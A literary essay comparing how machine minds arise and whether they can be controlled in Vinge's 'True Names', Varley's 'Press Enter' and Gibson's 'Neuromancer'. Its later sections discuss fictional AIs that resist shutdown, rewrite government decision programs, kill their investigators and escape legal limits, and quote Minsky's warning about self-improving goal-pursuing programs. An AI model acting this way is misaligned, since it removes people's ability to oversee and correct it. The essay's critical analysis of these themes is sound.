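# Machine minds in computer networks: John Varley's "Press Enter ■", Vernor Vinge's "True Names" and William Gibson's "Neuromancer"

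## What are the three stories, and what were computer networks like when they were written?

The novellas "True Names" by Vernor Vinge and "Press Enter ■" by John Varley and the novel "Neuromancer" by William Gibson are works of science fiction from 1981 to 1984. In each, somebody who is good with computers follows a trail through a network to a machine intelligence. Thinking computers in older stories were mostly single large machines in one place, but the intelligences in these works run, or come to run, on many connected computers at once.

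Critics treat "Neuromancer" as the central book of cyberpunk, the 1980s movement in science fiction about computer networks, hackers and corporate power, and they count "True Names" as an early example. Bruce Bethke coined the word for the title of a short story, and the editor Gardner Dozois spread it in a Washington Post article in 1984, after Vinge, Varley and Gibson had finished these stories. Varley fits the label least well. He made his name in the 1970s, and SFWA's *In Memoriam* (2025), an obituary from the American science fiction writers' association, notes that he set much of his work more than a century after humanity's expulsion from Earth.

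### "True Names"

"True Names", the oldest of the three, ends with the dates June 1979 to January 1980. Dell published it in 1981 in Binary Star #5, a paperback that paired it with George R. R. Martin's "Nightflyers". Bluejay Books reissued it on its own in November 1984, with an afterword by the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky. It was a finalist for the Hugo and the Nebula, the two best-known awards in science fiction, but won neither. According to the entry *Vinge, Vernor* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the story made Vinge's reputation.

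Roger Pollack, the hero of Vinge's *True Names* (1981), writes interactive "participation novels" in Northern California. Under the name Mr. Slippery, he is also a "warlock", or expert hacker, in a group called the Coven, whose members hide their legal names even from each other. Federal agents who have discovered his legal name come to his home and tell him to help them or lose his license to use a computer, in a country where 98 percent of jobs involve one.

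The agents are after the Mailman, a newcomer who usually takes a day or two to answer any message. He has been secretly rewriting the programs that government departments use to make decisions. The agents discovered this only because a few offices still kept their main records on paper. About thirty percent of the decision programs they could check directly had been tampered with. Pollack and a fellow warlock, Erythrina, set out to learn who the Mailman is.

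### "Press Enter ■"

Varley's novella "Press Enter ■" came out in the May 1984 issue of *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine*. The black square in the title stands for a flashing cursor, according to a note in Author Wars' *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine, May 1984*. In 1985 the story won the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards for best novella. The Hugo was Varley's third, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Varley, John*.

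In "Press Enter ■", Victor Apfel, a reclusive Korean War veteran of about fifty, answers his telephone and hears a recorded request to go to his neighbor's house. The call will repeat every ten minutes until he does. He finds the neighbor, Charles Kluge, dead across a computer keyboard. On the screen is an instruction to press Enter, which starts an interactive suicide note. A large deposit then appears in Victor's bank account. The police can find no record of Kluge, even with the tax authorities.

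Detective Osborne does not believe Kluge killed himself. Lisa Foo, a young Vietnamese programmer from Caltech, arrives in a silver Ferrari to find out what Kluge was doing with his machines, and she and Victor fall in love while she works. She learns that Kluge had been breaking into the computers of secretive government agencies, so there are many suspects. The story is, as the review site Fantasy Literature describes it, a romance, a murder mystery, a psychological drama and a horror story. The characters' names are computing jokes. Victor's surname, Apfel, is German for apple, the Lisa was an Apple computer, Osborne was a company that made portable computers, and a kluge is a clumsy fix that works.

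### "Neuromancer"

Ace Books published *Neuromancer*, Gibson's first novel, as a paperback in July 1984, with no special fanfare. The editor Terry Carr had commissioned it in 1981. Gibson has recalled writing it in "blind animal panic" because he feared losing the reader's attention, and he rewrote the first two-thirds a dozen times. SFWA's *Neuromancer* page lists the Hugo, the Nebula and the Philip K. Dick Award among its prizes. No other novel has won all three, partly because the Philip K. Dick Award goes only to books that first appear in paperback. Gibson has been nominated for the Hugo six times and won only for *Neuromancer*, according to Science Fiction Awards Database's *William Gibson*.

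Case, the main character, used to steal data for a living. When he stole from his employers, they damaged his nervous system so that he could no longer enter the matrix, or cyberspace, the shared visual representation of the world's computer data. His life in the underworld of Chiba City, Japan, is getting rapidly worse when a mercenary named Molly takes him to Armitage, a former soldier with money. Armitage pays for surgery to repair the damage, but also has the surgeons plant a slow poison in Case's blood to make sure that Case finishes the job.

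Armitage does not tell Case and Molly what the job is or who wants it done. They begin by stealing a recording of the mind of the Dixie Flatline, a dead hacker whose skills they need. On the side, they investigate Armitage. Their investigation leads them to Freeside, a resort in orbit; the Tessier-Ashpools, a rich family whose members take turns being frozen; and Wintermute, an artificial intelligence the family owns.

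### What the authors knew about computers

Only Vinge worked with computers for a living. He held a doctorate in mathematics and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University for thirty years, as the historian Janet Abbate recounts in *True Risks?*, her essay on the influence of early fiction about cyberspace. The idea for "True Names" came from a conversation he had with a stranger when both were logged into the same machine anonymously. They used TALK, a program that let two users type to each other. Each gave a silly name and tried to guess the other's real one. Vinge excused himself by claiming to be a personality simulator whose artificial nature would show if he went on talking. Afterward, he wrote, he realized he "had just lived a science-fiction story".

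Vinge's training shows in how Pollack goes online. He routes his connection through three changes of carrier, rents processor time on a satellite from dummy accounts, and checks his encryption before he goes near the Coven. He does not trust the government's standard encryption and prefers schemes that leaked out of universities over the objections of the National Security Agency (NSA). People in Vinge's profession were arguing about this at the time. The US government had adopted a standard cipher in 1976 with a 56-bit key, which Abbate calls relatively weak, and it restricted the export of anything stronger. She points out that Vinge understood how much computing power his imagined world would need, and that the shortage of it drives the plot at several points.

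Varley studied physics and then English in Michigan, and decided in 1971 to write science fiction. It is less clear how much he knew about computers. A Goodreads review of *Press Enter* describes an introduction in which Varley admitted that he hardly knew anything about them, faked a lot, and used a hacker's guidebook. This is one reader's memory, so the details may be wrong. Other reviewers there disagree about how convincing the computing is. A system administrator with more than thirty years' experience thinks the story has held up very well, while another reader complains that Varley did not seem to know the difference between software and data.

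Gibson knew very little about computers and has cheerfully admitted it. He mostly wanted their vocabulary. He told the critic Larry McCaffery that he learned computers had a spinning disk drive inside only when he bought one, after writing "Neuromancer". In 2004 he suggested that the novel owed much of its longevity to his "almost perfect ignorance" of the technology. He thought the parts he made up had stayed vivid, while the few parts where he knew something had aged, such as a rattling mechanical printer and Case's urgent demand for a modem.

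This can only be part of the explanation, since Vinge knew a great deal and "True Names" has aged well too. Vinge's narrator mentions that people have been playing the computer game Adventure for over forty years. That game dates from the mid-1970s, so the story can hardly take place before the late 2010s. Gibson had the 2030s in mind, though he kept dates out of the book. Varley took the biggest risk of the three by setting his story in the early 1980s, among machines that his readers could buy.

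### Real networks, 1979 to 1984

Most of Varley's readers had not bought a computer. When the US Census Bureau first asked, in 1984, about 8 percent of American households had one. Varley probably had to explain what a cursor is, though one Goodreads reviewer complains about the explanation.

The ARPANET was the closest real network to the ones these authors imagined. The US Defense Department's research agency had started it in 1969 to connect universities, laboratories and military sites. Mark Lottor, an engineer who later studied the old address tables, counted 213 hosts (computers with their own address on the network) in August 1981, 562 in August 1983 and 1,024 in October 1984. By the later dates, the tables also covered other networks joined to the ARPANET, the beginnings of the Internet. The network had more users than hosts, because many people typically shared one host through terminals.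 Abbate says relatively few people had heard of the Internet in 1981.

In 1983 the Defense Department also split off its operational military sites into a separate network, MILNET. Vinge had imagined a similar arrangement a few years earlier. In "True Names", the agents tell Pollack that the armed forces and the NSA have their own systems, "impractical though that is", and that this has kept the Mailman out.

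People at home had no access to the ARPANET, but they could buy a modem, a device that turns a computer's signals into sounds for a telephone line and back. A typical home modem of 1981 carried 300 bits per second, or about thirty characters a second, so a full screen of text took around a minute to arrive. Models four times as fast were spreading by 1984. The modem dialed one other computer, which might belong to a commercial service like CompuServe or to a hobbyist who ran a home "bulletin board" for messages. A board with a single telephone line could take only one caller at a time, and anyone else who dialed in got a busy signal.

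Home computers in 1984 connected to each other only for the length of a telephone call, not through one big network as readers today might imagine. The computers with lasting connections belonged to governments, universities, banks and large companies. The telephone system was the network that reached into every house, and Varley's story begins with a phone call.

Vinge imagined computing far beyond what was available when he wrote. The agents tell Pollack that an honest citizen would be content with "a few thousand megabytes of fast storage", which is tens of thousands of times the 64 kilobytes of memory in the Commodore 64, one of the most popular home computers of the period. Pollack's link to the network runs at around fifty thousand baud. People loosely treated a baud as one bit per second, which would make his link more than 160 times as fast as the 300-bit-per-second modem. The link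 is still slow by today's standards, and Vinge kept it slow deliberately.

### Terms

"True Names" distinguishes between the System and the Other Plane. The System is the worldwide body of connected computers, including the processors, satellites, cables and data. The Other Plane is the System as its users experience it, a world of magic with swamps and castles. They reach it through a Portal, a device with five electrodes that attach to the scalp. A narrow connection is enough because the Portal sends faint cues rather than pictures, and the user's imagination builds the scenery from them, much as a reader builds a scene from a few dozen words. Each stone on the path to the Coven stands for a step from one information network to the next, and a traveler who misreads the cues drops back into the ordinary world.

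Gibson's matrix, like the Other Plane, turns data into a place, but this one is made of colored light and geometric shapes. The data of banks and corporations appears as cubes and pyramids. Case enters the matrix using a portable console and electrodes on his forehead, which he calls "jacking in". The defenses around the data are called ICE, short for intrusion countermeasures electronics, and a program that cuts through them is an icebreaker. Artificial intelligences are legal in Gibson's world under strict limits. They are policed by the Turing Registry, an international authority named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose agents are the Turing police. Vinge also named a program after Turing, the dragon that guards the Coven's castle.

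Three more terms concern where a machine mind comes from. An emergent mind arises from many simpler parts working together, without anyone having built it as a mind. "Press Enter ■" uses the phrase "critical mass" for the idea that enough connected computers might become aware in this way. In physics, critical mass is the amount of nuclear fuel needed to keep a chain reaction going. A kernel is normally the core of an operating system, but in "True Names" it is a small program that somebody wrote to live in large computer systems and grow there.

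## How does a machine mind come to exist in each story?

A team of government programmers wrote the program that grew into the mind in "True Names", and a rich woman had the two minds in "Neuromancer" built. In "Press Enter ■", nobody finds out where the mind came from. Varley's characters do discuss whether computers might become aware simply because enough of them are on a network, a possibility that Vinge's and Gibson's characters don't discuss.

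### Kluge's theory in "Press Enter ■"

In "Press Enter ■", the theory of how a machine mind could arise comes from Kluge, Victor's dead neighbor, and Lisa Foo explains it to Victor. When Victor asks whether she worries that computers will take over, she says no, because computers are stupid and useless without programming. She thinks the people who run the computers have already taken over. But Kluge had been eavesdropping on artificial intelligence laboratories and reading a lot of brain research, and she believes he was looking for something that computers and brain cells have in common.

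Lisa first rejects the old speculation that a computer with as many transistors (electronic switches) as the brain has neurons (nerve cells) would become aware of itself. She calls this "baloney" and says that a transistor isn't a neuron, and that a quintillion transistors are no better than a dozen.

Kluge seems to have thought so too, because he instead compared the neuron with a whole computer, the small 8-bit kind that people were buying for their homes. This explains why his house was full of Ataris and Sinclairs when he had access to much more powerful machines. As far as Lisa can tell, he found nothing. An 8-bit computer is more complex than a neuron, but no computer comes anywhere near a brain. She isn't sure the comparison makes sense, any more than comparing a color with a mass.

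Lisa concedes one similarity between brains and computers, which is connection. Each neuron is linked to many others, and the messages among them determine what people think and remember. Computers also send each other messages, and Lisa can reach a million others from her own. So Kluge adapted the old idea of a "critical mass" computer, one that becomes aware once it is big enough. He thought the number of computers might matter, rather than the size of any one of them. There used to be thousands, and now there were millions, in cars, wristwatches and kitchens. Kluge wanted to know if that could be enough for awareness. When Victor asks what Kluge decided, Lisa says she doesn't know, because he was just getting started.

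### Why would counting computers work better than counting transistors?

In "Press Enter ■", it is hard to see why linking home computers would produce a mind if adding transistors wouldn't. Lisa thinks more transistors don't help because they are the wrong sort of thing, but she has just said that a home computer isn't much like a neuron either. Home computers are also made of transistors. One with 64 kilobytes of memory had somewhat under a million, most of them in the memory chips, so a million such computers would have less than a trillion. That is about a millionth of the quintillion transistors that Lisa considers no better than a dozen.

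Kluge's best defense is that the arrangement of the parts matters. A transistor only switches a current, while a computer has a memory and can respond to the same message differently depending on earlier ones. Neurons also change with use. A small computer might therefore be a better building block than a transistor, and a million of them constantly exchanging messages might do something that a collection of switches can't.

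But if so, Kluge should have been counting connections, and most of the computers on Lisa's list had none. The timer in a microwave oven had no link outside the oven. A home computer with a modem could reach one other machine at a time, whereas a typical neuron has thousands of connections. Lisa may be able to call any of a million computers, but that doesn't mean they are exchanging messages with each other.

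A million computers is also few compared with the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain. A honeybee has about a million neurons, so if each computer stands for one neuron, Lisa's network is about the size of a bee's brain. She says it is really bigger than a human brain, because it holds more information than humanity could cope with in a million years. But holding a lot of information isn't enough to make a mind, since a large library also holds more than anybody could read and isn't conscious.

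The comparison with physics doesn't support the theory. Physicists know why uranium has a critical mass. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms, and in a large enough lump, enough neutrons hit atoms before escaping to keep the reaction going. Nobody in "Press Enter ■" suggests what could pass between computers in a similar way and build up into awareness.

Lisa becomes less sure as she and Victor go on talking in bed. She says nobody knows what awareness is, and there may be some in a single neuron or even in a chip. If a chip has some, awareness might not need a critical mass, and she was too quick to dismiss the quintillion transistors. Their conversation doesn't explain how the machine mind came to exist, and Varley doesn't present it as an explanation.

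### What does Victor actually find out?

Victor soon forgets about what he calls "our mythical hyper-computer". The next clues point to the government. Lisa follows Kluge's tracks into the computers of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NSA, and something there notices her. She takes it for a watchdog program and spends five hours making sure that it hasn't traced her. She tells Victor that Kluge helped design the NSA's biggest installations.

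Lisa is then fatally injured in an apparent suicide attempt. While she lies in the hospital, Victor tells Detective Osborne that he suspects the NSA. Osborne reasonably objects that government killers would have taken Kluge's computers away and would never have let Lisa near them. He and Victor then go to Kluge's house, where a computer offers to tell them more if they press Enter. Osborne presses it, and the screen replies "YOU LOOKED" and starts to flicker. Victor next finds himself in his car in the closed garage with the engine running. Osborne has gone home and shot himself.

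In "Press Enter ■", Victor's only direct contact with the mind is a telephone call. He hears a dial tone, then silence, and then something he describes as a soul breathing on the wires. He promises to leave it alone, and it hangs up. He admits that he doesn't know what the NSA has "incubated". The agency might have made the mind on purpose, the mind might have "just happened", or the agency might have nothing to do with it. Kluge's theory would fit an accident, inside or outside the NSA, but Victor has no evidence for one.

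His condition also makes his judgment unreliable. He has epilepsy and has recently spent two weeks in a hospital with repeated seizures. Since Lisa was injured, he has been eating a tranquilizer called Tranxene "like candy" and imagining himself back in a Korean prison camp. He gives up the drug only after the telephone call, so grief and heavy sedation could explain the breathing he hears on the silent line. Flickering screens can set off seizures in some people with epilepsy, which could explain his blackouts without a machine mind.

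Still, Victor can't have imagined everything, unless he is making up the whole story. The newspaper reports Osborne's death. While he was sane, Osborne had doubted that either Kluge or Lisa wanted to die, and the crime laboratory was sure that nobody had been in the house with Lisa. I think the natural reading is that something reached these people through the screen. It need not have been aware, though, since a program that could drive people to suicide would be a fearsome weapon even without awareness.

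### The Mailman in "True Names"

In "True Names", the Mailman turns out to be an NSA watchdog program. Pollack learns this at the end of the story, after he and Erythrina have destroyed it. He tracks her down in person and finds that she is Debby Charteris, an old woman in Rhode Island, and she tells him what the Mailman was.

She tells him that about ten years earlier an NSA team tried to automate the protection of computer systems. The team wrote a kernel that was neither very effective nor very aware by itself, but was meant to gain power and awareness gradually, whatever mistakes the human operators might make. It was slow, expensive and used an enormous amount of data space. The managers also saw a resemblance to Frankenstein, or at least a threat to their own power, and they cancelled the project.

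Erythrina guesses that somebody left a copy of the kernel behind. Pollack is sarcastic, but she finds it quite likely because researchers are careless about anything outside their immediate work. On one of her own defense projects, her colleagues lost track of thousands of megabytes. The kernel was small enough to overlook and needed no attention once it was running. It grew over the years, partly because its authors had written it to grow and partly because the networks around it became more powerful.

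The program needed hours of processing to produce a few seconds of self-awareness, which also explains why the Mailman took so long to answer messages. Pollack and Erythrina had thought the delay was due to distance and that whoever was behind the Mailman was somewhere off the Earth, but the program was on the System the whole time. It left anything it had to do quickly to ordinary programs and to simulators, which imitate a person without being one. Only the part that held conversations was aware, and that part never worked in real time.

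In "True Names", Erythrina says that the Mailman's programs had run for several years, but that the Mailman had experienced only fifteen or twenty hours of human-type awareness. If "several" means three, 20 hours of awareness in 26,280 hours of running is about one hour in every 1,300. At that rate, ten seconds of awareness would take about 3.6 hours, and a reply that took a full day would contain just over a minute of thought. The real rate would have changed over time, since both the program and the networks were growing.

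Pollack at first finds this ridiculous. He has met plenty of simulators, and they start to repeat themselves if you talk to them for long enough. He says that being a person is more than showing the symptoms, and that a program that really was a person would need databases so large that the processors of their time couldn't run it in real time. Erythrina replies that the Mailman's conversational part never did run in real time, so his objection doesn't apply. I think this is the cleverest idea about machine minds in the three stories, because Vinge uses a practical limit of computers to solve his mystery.

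The Mailman is only partly an emergent mind. The NSA team intended the kernel to become aware, but they didn't intend to leave it running. The System provides the capacity for a mind, and the kernel is the reason that capacity turns into one. Kluge's theory in "Press Enter ■" lacks such a reason. The kernel's role also fits Lisa's claim that computers are good for nothing without programming.

Almost all of this comes from Erythrina, who studied the Mailman's remains and traced them back to the research project. Pollack can't check her account, and she admits she has lied to him a little. But the account has some support, because a member of the Coven has noticed Mailman-like activity continuing on the System, and Erythrina confesses to causing it. She has adapted the kernel to accept a human personality, and she transfers a little more of herself into it each time she goes online. She expects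 this second mind to outlive her body and to be as slow as the Mailman, at least until she designs faster processors.

### Wintermute and Neuromancer

Gibson's machine minds are built deliberately. Wintermute runs on a mainframe computer in Berne, and Neuromancer on another in Rio de Janeiro. The Tessier-Ashpool family owns both. Marie-France Tessier, who founded the family business with her husband, Ashpool, commissioned the two minds, as her daughter 3Jane explains to Molly. Gibson never says who programmed them.

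Marie-France wanted her family to live in symbiosis with artificial intelligences, which would make the company's decisions. The family would become something like an immortal hive, with each person a unit in a larger being. Ashpool disliked this plan and strangled her. The official story seems to have been different, since the Finn, a dealer in stolen goods who helps Case and Molly, has heard that she died in a laboratory accident. After her death the family lost its direction, and her project stopped halfway.

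The two machines have different talents, and Wintermute's is acting on the world. It sorts information very fast, improvises, and takes over locks, robots and telephones. It has little personality, so it talks to Case by imitating people he knows, in scenes built from his memories. It can also construct a personality for somebody else. Armitage, the man who hires Case, is a mentally ill veteran named Corto. Wintermute contacted him through a small computer in a French hospital and gradually turned him into Armitage, but this new personality breaks down before the job is over.

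Neuromancer needs no masks and appears to Case as a boy on a beach. It tells him that personality is its medium. It can also record people so completely that the copies go on living. On the beach Case meets a copy of his dead girlfriend, Linda Lee, who remembers him, gets upset with him and doesn't know that she is a copy. The Dixie Flatline, a dead hacker on Case's team, is a much cruder recording. He is stored in read-only memory, which nobody can add to, so he forgets their conversation when Case briefly disconnects him. Case tells 3Jane that Neuromancer is like a giant version of this kind of recording, except that its memory can change.

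Wintermute tells Case that it is only part of a "potential entity". It compares dealing with it to dealing with a man whose brain lobes have been severed, and reaching only a small part of the left side.

### Why are the two halves separate?

Gibson is clearer about what separates the two halves, Wintermute and Neuromancer, than about why they are separate. The Flatline tells Case that the Turing police would wipe any artificial intelligence that began to make itself smarter, and guesses that his and Case's job is to cut the hardwired "shackles" that hold Wintermute back. A password would help to release Wintermute, but its hardware prevents it from knowing the password. Wintermute says this would be true even if Case found out the password and told it.

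Marie-France may have had a single mind built in two pieces so that neither would break the Turing rules. This would fit Wintermute's comparison with a divided brain, but neither Wintermute nor 3Jane gives this reason when explaining the machines, and 3Jane says that her mother could be extremely secretive. Alternatively, the halves may have had different jobs in the family's future, with Wintermute making the decisions and Neuromancer preserving the people. Neuromancer complains that Ashpool killed Marie-France before it could read "the book of her days", which suggests that she had meant the machine to record her.

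Marie-France probably planned for the two halves to join eventually. Wintermute feels compelled to unite with the other half without knowing why, and compares itself to a salmon swimming upstream. At the end, Case concludes that Marie-France must have built in this compulsion. He has by then briefly glimpsed the structure she designed, which supports his conclusion, but he has no plans or documents to prove it.

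### How do they join?

The union requires a program, a key and a word. The program is Kuang Grade Mark Eleven, a Chinese military virus. It gets through the family's ICE by slowly imitating it for about six hours, so the defenses don't detect anything foreign. Meanwhile, Molly enters the Villa Straylight, the family's home at the tip of Freeside, to reach a locked room at its center. The lock is mechanical, so Wintermute can't open it from the network. It had somebody hide the key in a drawer twenty years earlier, and Molly collects it.

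Inside the room is a jeweled head that works as a computer terminal. Someone has to speak the password to it just as Case drives the virus through to the lock on the hardwiring. Only 3Jane knows the word, which she learned as a child, perhaps from her mother's diaries. She says it with Molly's hands around her throat and Case shouting that otherwise nothing in her life will ever change. Gibson describes the word only as three high, pure notes and calls them "a true name". This could be a nod to Vinge, but the belief that you can command a spirit by learning its name is much older than either writer.

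Some time later, the merged mind speaks to Case from the wall screen of his hotel room, using the Finn's face. It says it is no longer Wintermute. "I'm the matrix, Case," it tells him, and it describes itself as the sum total of "the whole show." Case asks if this is what 3Jane's mother wanted. It says no, because she couldn't have imagined what the mind would be like. It has also found another of its own kind, through radio signals from the Centauri system recorded in the 1970s.

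Gibson never explains how joining two computers, in Berne and Rio, produces a mind that is the world's data. In the hotel room, Case has only the mind's own claim to be this. It has altered the Turing Registry's records and moved money between banks, but a very good hacker might have done the same. The last page gives better evidence. As Case passes the data of an American power authority, he sees the small, distant figures of the boy from the beach, Linda Lee and himself. So Neuromancer's recordings are no longer in the Tessier-Ashpools' computers, or at least not only there.

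### The origins side by side

Neither Vinge nor Gibson gives Kluge's theory much support. The System and the matrix are both far larger than any network of 1984, and neither becomes aware by itself. The joined mind tells Case that until it existed, there was nobody to answer the signals from Centauri. In both stories, a machine mind starts as a program that somebody designed to be intelligent, and the surprise is what the program grows into. Only Varley leaves open the possibility that nobody designed the mind, and he can do so because his narrator knows so little.

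| Story | Built or accidental? | One program or the whole network? | How does the reader learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Press Enter ■" | Unknown: the NSA may have built it, by design or by accident, or had no part in it | Unknown, though Victor fears the whole network | Lisa describes Kluge's theory, and Victor later guesses while ill and sedated |
| "True Names" | An NSA team built the kernel, and apparently left a copy running by accident | One program that spread through the System | Erythrina explains it after destroying the Mailman |
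| "Neuromancer" | Marie-France had both halves built, but didn't foresee the result | Two programs, which become the whole matrix by their own account | Wintermute, Neuromancer and 3Jane each explain a part, and the joined mind describes itself |

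## What do the minds want, and can anyone control them?

First impressions of what these minds want are each partly wrong: that the Mailman in "True Names" carries a purpose too far, that the mind in "Press Enter ■" has a purpose nobody can know, and that Wintermute in "Neuromancer" has a built-in drive to be free. Those who try to control the minds also get something wrong each time.

### What is the Mailman trying to do?

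The US government in "True Names" has relied on automated planning for thirty years. Its decision programs allocate resources, suggest laws and outline military strategy, so anyone who can rewrite them can govern without persuading or threatening officials. The Mailman has been doing this for at least a year when someone notices that paper records at the Federal Screw Standards Commission don't match decisions issued in the commission's name. Investigators then compare the decision programs with their paper copies and find differences there too.

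The thirty percent figure covers only the older departments because the agents can't check the others directly, so the true extent could be larger or smaller. The agents tell Pollack that a large team of technicians and lawyers would need months to make just the changes found so far, and they can't work out who benefits from those changes.

The Mailman also recruits hackers by offering them countries to rule. It presents a coup in Venezuela as a demonstration, and a Coven member called DON.MAC supposedly runs the country. Erythrina watches DON.MAC online for two thousand hours and never sees a real person behind the mask. She concludes that he is dead, that a simulator has replaced him, and that the Mailman means to learn the warlocks' legal names and kill them one at a time. When she and Pollack start to investigate, Pollack gets a message that he could have ruled and is now as good as dead.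 Soon afterward, a launching laser hits the satellite they have just left.

At the end of Vinge's "True Names", Erythrina explains that the Mailman "was only doing what he had been designed to do", which was to protect the System from everyone, including its owners. She suspects that the Mailman would eventually have announced itself and used nuclear blackmail on the rest of the world.

The kernel's programmers meant it to grow despite its operators' mistakes, but a guard that can ignore mistakes can also ignore orders, since an order to shut down might be a mistake. Its instruction to guard the System leads to both the murders and the rewritten programs, because it sees hackers and officials who can reprogram it as threats to the System.

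The Mailman's instruction contained no stopping point, so it is misleading to say that it carries its purpose too far. The reader also has only Erythrina's word for the motive, and she has a reason to make it sound innocent because she is using the kernel herself by then. The Mailman's actions are also strange for a guardian. In the final battle, its simulator sets off three warheads in their silos in Utah to make a point, nearly a billion people are left with blank screens, and an economic depression follows. Pollack and Erythrina share the blame for the outage, since they had seized much of the world's computing power to fight the Mailman.

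### Minsky's warning

In his 1984 afterword to "True Names", Minsky expected programmers to stop spelling out each step of a procedure. Instead, they would tell an intelligent program what they wanted, and it would write the code. He thought this was dangerous, partly because people don't know what they want as clearly as they suppose. A program free to choose its methods may also misunderstand its instructions, as in the old tales of wishes that go wrong.

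Minsky worried most about programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful. He wrote that "it would require but the slightest accident of careless design" for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. They might mean well and protect us from ourselves, or decide that we couldn't carry out our own mission, as the computer HAL does in Arthur C. Clarke's work. People would be tempted to build them anyway, to save the effort of working out their own desires, just as somebody with three wishes, Minsky suggested, might well begin by asking the genie what to wish for.

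Minsky puts the Mailman among these machines and says that it has "motives of its very own". But in Erythrina's account, the motive came from the National Security Agency. His point about servants fits a little better, though the Mailman may have understood its instructions perfectly. The team deliberately made the program independent of its operators, so the flaw in its design was not a slight accident. The accident was that somebody apparently left a copy running. Vinge's story is therefore at least as much about careless disposal as about the careless design that worried Minsky.

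### Can Pollack trust Erythrina?

When the battle ends, Pollack and Erythrina control every connected computer on or near the Earth. They consider keeping this power, but Erythrina runs a simulation and finds that they would have to destroy four to six major cities, perhaps more, and set up a secret police. They decide that they would be worse than the government, so they give the power back.

The government then uses each as a check on the other, letting only one go online at a time and keeping the other in reserve. Virginia, the agent in charge of Pollack, tells him she doesn't think the government could tolerate either of them if there weren't two.

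Within ten weeks of the battle, the Slimey Limey, an old friend from the Coven, warns Pollack that something like the Mailman is still active and that its style reminds him of Erythrina. Virginia is listening in, so Pollack makes her hear the name of another hacker, Robin Hood, instead. He goes to Erythrina's apartment building with a gun, but three young guards take it from him. He then tells himself that if she is a monster he can't stop her anyway, and that if he survives she must be innocent. This is a weak test, because a new Mailman might spare him for being harmless or useful, or because it liked him.

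Better evidence in her favor comes from the end of the battle. She gave up her power more slowly than Pollack did, so for a moment she could have ruled alone, and she didn't. She also tells him what she has done with the kernel when she could have kept quiet. She says he could probably still stop her, and seems to wait for his verdict.

But she tells him that the agents bugging her apartment are hearing a false conversation, in which the two of them comfort each other. So she already controls what the government can find out about her. Vinge also doesn't say whether she has stopped the kernel from acting independently of its operators.

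Minsky asks whether a copy like hers would be a genuine extension of the person or a new being that only resembled her. If it is a new being, Pollack has judged the wrong being. He knows the old woman, having worked with her for more than a year, but the copy that will outlive her may have thousands of years to change.

Pollack smiles and lets her continue. He thinks every race must pass through a time when its "future slavery or greatness rests on the goodwill of one or two persons", and is thankful that the person is Erythrina. He expects this time to last for years or decades, until everybody has the computing power that now takes a whole planet's resources. It isn't obvious that people will be safer when billions of them have that much power, since three such powers have just wrecked the world economy by fighting for a few minutes.

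### Would a machine mind notice people?

In "Press Enter ■", reprinted in *The Best of Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine* (Dozois, 1988), Victor asks whether a network of computers would run people's lives if it became aware. Lisa wonders why it would care. She doubts that it would want worship or try to abolish emotion like a computer in a 1950s film. She thinks applying human values to such a mind would be "pretty stupid" when nobody understands human awareness. She suggests that the network might not notice people any more than people notice the cells in their bodies.

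But people do notice their cells when something goes wrong with them. Kluge and Lisa both break into the computers of secret agencies, where the mind may have started, so they are more like an infection than healthy tissue. Even if Lisa's comparison of people to cells holds for most of humanity, it might not protect her.

In "Press Enter ■", Kluge, Lisa and Osborne all die in what look like suicides, and Victor nearly dies too. If the mind also arranged the suicide notes, it must have been aware of its victims, so Victor can't be right that it crushed them without noticing, as he might a mosquito. Kluge's note is a computer program that calls up his real will, so its author knew his files. Lisa is sure that Kluge didn't write it, because his programs were cluttered and this one doesn't have a spare line. Lisa's own note mentions Victor and his problems. It is printed on a T-shirt, which is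 what she always wore, and somebody ordered the shirt three days before she was fatally injured.

The mind doesn't seem hostile to people in general. It can reach anybody with a telephone, yet Victor's neighbors come to no harm, and all of the known victims had been investigating Kluge's secrets or, in Kluge's case, collecting them. It behaves like the watchdog program Lisa has described to Victor, which guards a computer by displaying "You looked, you looked, you dirty crook!" to careless intruders and attacking them. When Osborne presses Enter, the screen shows "YOU LOOKED". The mind leaves Victor alone when he promises over the telephone that he doesn't want to know any more.

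Self-defense doesn't explain everything, though. Lisa had destroyed what she took and promised never to meddle in such places again, and she died anyway. The offer to tell Osborne more is also odd for a mind that wants privacy, and may be a trap for people who are still curious. Victor warns Osborne not to press Enter, but is standing beside him when the screen starts to flicker. The next time Victor sees the message, he is alone, and he switches the computer off without harm.

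The mind is probably defensive toward people who know about it and indifferent to everybody else. It clearly wants to stay hidden, but nobody finds out what else it does.

### Victor pulls out the wires

Nobody in "Press Enter ■" knows how to control the mind. Before her death, Lisa worries more about controlling herself. Kluge's machines give her political power, and she tells Victor she isn't wise enough to do good with it or to give it up. She passes a magnet over the tapes and disks to erase much of what Kluge collected, but she intends to keep some of it.

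After Lisa dies, Victor has a garbage company strip Kluge's house to the walls. He gets rid of his own radio, car, refrigerator and electric clock. He gives the money Kluge left him to a scholarship fund for Vietnamese refugees and their children, who can study anything except computer science. After the telephone call, he has the telephone taken out. The power company won't remove its wires until he goes up on the roof with an axe. He pulls the wiring out of his walls and checks the house for metal with a magnet, because Lisa once told him that signals can travel along the lines that carry household current.

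Victor Apfel, the narrator of "Press Enter ■", now lives by candlelight, grows most of his own food and takes no medicine for his epilepsy. He still needs running water for the garden, and the story ends with him wondering whether the mind could come through the pipes.

Cutting himself off probably doesn't protect him. The mind had already hung up before he did it, and if it can arrange deaths that look like suicides, it could presumably find another way to reach him. He may be alive because he promised the mind he wouldn't tell anyone anything, a promise he has broken by telling the story.

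### The law in "Neuromancer"

In Gibson's novel, people have anticipated the danger and passed laws. The Turing Registry keeps a number for each artificial intelligence and limits how intelligent it may become. Case tells Molly that some are no smarter than dogs, and that most of the bright ones are military. The Turing police threaten to wipe any that make themselves smarter. The Flatline describes a further threat, saying that every one ever built has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead", though Gibson doesn't explain the device.

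Wintermute also has limited Swiss citizenship, although the Tessier-Ashpools own its computer and its original software. The Flatline finds this funny and compares it to owning somebody's brain while the thoughts inside have Swiss citizenship.

The Registry has trouble telling a company's actions from those of its machine. The company is allowed to do many things that the machine isn't allowed to do for itself, and the Flatline doesn't see how anyone could tell which of them is acting. A review on MostlyFiction interprets the split between Wintermute and Neuromancer as protection from the Turing police, but the novel never confirms this.

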